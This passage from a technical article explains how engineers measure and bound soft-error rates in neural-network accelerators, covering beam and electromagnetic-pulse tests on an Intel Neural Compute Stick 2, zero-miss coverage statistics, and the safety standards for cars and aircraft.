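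A neutron beam test doesn't need a fault model, because real particles strike a real chip. It also gives an error rate per hour, which software injection does not. Engineers divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre, then multiply by the natural flux. If a chip makes 100 errors after 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, its error rate at sea level, where the standard reference flux is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, would be 13 errors per billion hours, or 13 FIT. At 40,000 feet, where the reference flux is about 6,000, the rate would be 6,000 FIT.

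In beam tests, engineers see the wrong output but not the circuit where the fault began, and they have time for only a small selection of images. Rech warns that a biased selection, such as images without objects, would give unrealistic results. His group therefore uses circuit-level injection and beam tests to find the error patterns that faults in logic produce, software injection to reproduce those patterns in complete networks, and beam tests to get realistic error rates.

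Electromagnetic pulses are a cheaper way to disturb a real chip. A small coil just above the package sends out a brief magnetic pulse that induces currents in the chip's wiring. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) used this method on a small USB accelerator in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They aimed at a spot where pulses often had an effect and applied 256 single pulses per network in each condition. After each pulse, the stick's results on 512 photographs fell into one of four groups.

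| Network | Stick's state at the pulse | No real change | Small change | Collapse until reload | Stick failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Running | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Running | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | Running | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

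In a collapse, accuracy fell from over 70% to below 5% and stayed there for every later image, but the stick reported no error. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time. Pulses also caused collapses when the stick was idle with a model already loaded, so checking the model only when it is loaded is not enough. An ordinary checksum is not possible because the stick's software cannot read the weights back. Kučerák and colleagues suggest classifying a known test image at intervals instead.

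The researchers examined ResNet-50's outputs in 22 collapses. In 12, the network gave every image the same label, and many of its class scores were at the limit of the number format. In the other 10, the scores stayed within their normal range but were mostly wrong, so a range check on the final output would have missed them. The researchers could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted weights, instructions or settings such as scale factors, and a typical software test covers only the weights.

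These percentages come from a sensitive spot that the team had searched for, so they are not failure rates in service. When the team sent pulses to 2,750 random positions while the stick was idle, only three caused a clear collapse. All the results come from one stick, and the team did not run an equally long test without pulses. They describe the work as a study of how the device responds to disturbances, not a prediction of its soft-error rate. The work still shows that a commercial chip can fail silently and persistently in ways that a list of flipped weights does not capture.

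### What zero misses can prove

Suppose engineers inject 100,000 faults and the protection misses none of the harmful ones. If the true chance of a miss per injection is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent injections is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If 100,000 trials produce no misses, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000. A single miss would raise that limit to about 4.7 in 100,000.

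Whether this result is good enough depends on the upset rate. At the rate that Li and colleagues used for on-chip memory, ResNet-50's weights would have upsets at about 16,400 FIT. Multiplying that by 3 in 100,000 gives up to 0.5 FIT of undetected harmful faults. That would fit within an allowance of 2 FIT for a car's perception chip, but would use up to half of the 1 FIT limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

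Diagnostic coverage is a stricter measure because it counts only dangerous faults. If 2% of flips are harmful, 100,000 injections include about 2,000 harmful ones. If the diagnostic misses none of them, the test shows a miss rate below 0.15%, or coverage above 99.85%. The table shows how many injections are needed for higher claims.

| Claimed coverage | Harmful faults, none missed | Random flips, if 2% are harmful |
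|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| 99.9999% | 3 million | 150 million |

The 99% coverage typical of ASIL D hardware is easy to support statistically, but near-perfect coverage is harder to support. A result of "100%" in a paper usually means only that the experiment was too small to find a miss.

Fault injections count as separate tests only if they are independent. Geissler and colleagues tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, so their 500,000 runs covered only 500 separate sets of faults. If a protection method missed nothing in such a test, the statistical upper limit on the share of fault sets it could miss would be 0.6%. Treating all 500,000 runs as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 6 in a million.

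The limit also covers only the kinds of fault that engineers injected. If 10% of a chip's dangerous faults are in control circuits and the test leaves those out, the protection could cover only 90% of dangerous faults, even if it missed none in a billion injections.

### When the network or its software changes

Li and colleagues found that a network's resistance to errors depends on how engineers deploy it, so retraining can invalidate old fault-injection results. A new set of images can also invalidate them by changing the false-alarm rate and the mix of errors.

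A new compiler can change how faults affect accuracy even if the weights stay the same. The compiler helps decide how the chip divides up a layer and how long each weight stays in a register, which are the quantities in the corrected accuracy formula. It may also change the number format or the order of the additions. In the tests of the Intel stick, with the same network and pulse settings, sending several images to the accelerator at once instead of one at a time raised the share of pulses that made it fail from about 25% to about 48%.

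The upset rate of a memory cell does not depend on the network, so a beam measurement of that rate stays valid after a network update as long as the chip and its operating conditions stay the same. But the share of upsets that cause harm must be measured again, unless there is an argument that the update could not affect it. The new test can be fairly small, because detecting 3,000 harmful faults without a miss is enough to support a claim of 99.9% coverage for the new version.

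### Do hardware faults matter next to ordinary mistakes?

In *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024) argue that errors caused by hardware faults are more dangerous than the mistakes a neural network makes on fault-free hardware. An ordinary mistake tends to confuse similar things, such as a bus and a truck, but a flipped bit can make the network classify a bus as an albatross. They are responding to researchers who doubt that neural networks need protection from hardware faults at all, because soft errors are rare and even the best networks make mistakes without them.

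To test this, the researchers sorted the classes of two general image collections by what a self-driving car would need to do. The safety-critical groups included people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large structures, but not household objects or small animals. They counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object out of its safety-critical group, for example from "person" to "car" or "flower". They then flipped single bits in the layer outputs of 25 classifiers. About 1% to 4% of the flips changed the label.

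| Image collection | Dangerous share of ordinary mistakes | Dangerous share of fault-induced errors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6–8% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 20% | 37% |

Regrouping the ImageNet classes in two other ways did not change the overall pattern. But the figures depend on the images. About 30% of the sampled ImageNet pictures showed safety-critical objects, so a fault that replaced labels at random would produce a dangerous share of nearly 30%. The measured share was 26%, which suggests that faults replace labels almost at random. On a road, where most objects matter, both shares would probably be higher.

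The definition of danger also leaves out false alarms, as did the one in the Intel and UBC safety case. Rahman and colleagues consider mistaking a flower for a boy overcautious but safe, whereas Qutub and colleagues assume that detecting objects that aren't there can also be hazardous.

These figures are shares of errors, not rates, so settling the question requires an hourly calculation. At 30 frames a second, a network processes 108,000 images an hour. The calculation assumes that it gets 1% of them wrong on fault-free hardware, which is about as good as the best traffic-sign classifier in the study. It also assumes that activations and weights each suffer bit flips at 1,000 FIT, and it uses the shares measured for ResNet-50 in the Intel and UBC safety case, where 1.3% of activation flips changed the answer. For weights, one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, which makes the answer wrong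 for about 58% of images. If the weights stay corrupted for half an hour on average, each of these harmful flips causes about 31,000 wrong answers.

| Source of error | Wrong images per hour | Dangerous share | Dangerous images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own mistakes | 1,080 | 7% | 76 |
| Activation faults | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 26% | 3.4 × 10^−9 |
| Weight faults | 1 × 10^−3 | 26% (assumed) | 2.5 × 10^−4 |

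Ordinary mistakes produce about 20 billion times as many dangerous images as activation faults do. A dangerous share four times as high makes little difference to a ratio that large. The ratio falls to about 300,000 for weight faults because they persist. Rahman and colleagues did not test weight faults.

Counting images still exaggerates the gap, because tracking software can filter out most isolated mistakes but not half an hour of wrong answers. Counting dangerous episodes is fairer. In the example, harmful weight faults occur at a rate of 31 FIT. If ordinary errors caused one dangerous episode per million kilometres, which is 100,000 FIT at 100 km/h, they would cause about 3,000 times as many episodes as the weight faults. If the example used the on-chip memory rate of 16,400 FIT, the ratio would fall to about 200.

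On these assumptions, the side that stresses ordinary errors is right that they account for most of the risk. Removing every hardware fault in this example would lower the total only from 100,031 to 100,000 FIT, so excellent hardware can't make up for a poor network. But engineers still can't ignore hardware faults, because even with a perfect network, 31 FIT of hardware failures would remain, about three times the ASIL D limit for a whole safety goal. The standards for malfunctions and for insufficient performance set separate requirements, and a vehicle has to meet both.

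A more accurate network is not necessarily more fault tolerant. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, InceptionResNetV2 classified 80% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71% for MobileNetV2. But 1.3% of faults changed InceptionResNetV2's correct answers, compared with 0.6% for MobileNetV2.

### What would assessors accept?

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes safety as risk below a tolerable level, where risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity. The tolerable level depends on the use, and engineers cannot set it alone, so the report calls for a dialogue between them, companies, regulators and the public. The safety case has to show that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable in the conditions the designers planned for.

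The report contrasts a 5% error rate on ImageNet, which counts as excellent in machine learning, with the failure rates below 10^−9 that current methods for safety-critical software can support. Its committee considers the gap practically impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image and the second kind of limit is normally per hour. At 30 frames a second, a limit of 10^−9 per hour, read literally, would allow about one error in 10^14 images. But most misclassified images do not cause a failure, and the committee relies on this when it concludes that the rest of the system should make safe decisions even though perception is often uncertain. One way to do this is to combine cameras with radar and laser scanners.

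The committee's main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers need to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. For example, the accuracy figure that machine-learning researchers report as a result is one input to a safety engineer's calculation.

Kučerák and colleagues point out that functional-safety standards allow some failures, but the manufacturer is expected to know how a chip can fail. That is difficult with commercial accelerators, because their makers publish little about how these chips fail.

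Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for setting an acceptable risk from the network's ordinary errors under ISO 21448. One requires the automated function to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Others require its benefits to outweigh any new risks, or the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers then turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads.

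Aviation specialists disagree about whether a trained network has a failure rate at all. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that the question had divided discussion around the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, much as it had for conventional software. EASA's draft guidance at the time accepted failure rates for machine-learning models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has none. If a network has a failure rate, applicants can add it to the hardware's rate and compare the total with one limit. If it doesn't, they need a numerical argument for the hardware and a separate argument for the model, based on process and performance. SAE and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

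EASA expects its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI to maintain aviation's current level of safety. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, the proposal would also allow controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas. A traffic detector that only advises the pilot could accumulate flight hours this way, but the zero-miss limit applies to those hours too. Ten million hours without a dangerous hardware failure would show a rate below 300 FIT. Showing a rate below 1 FIT would take 3 billion hours, or a century of flying for 10,000 airliners, and crews would have to notice every silent error.
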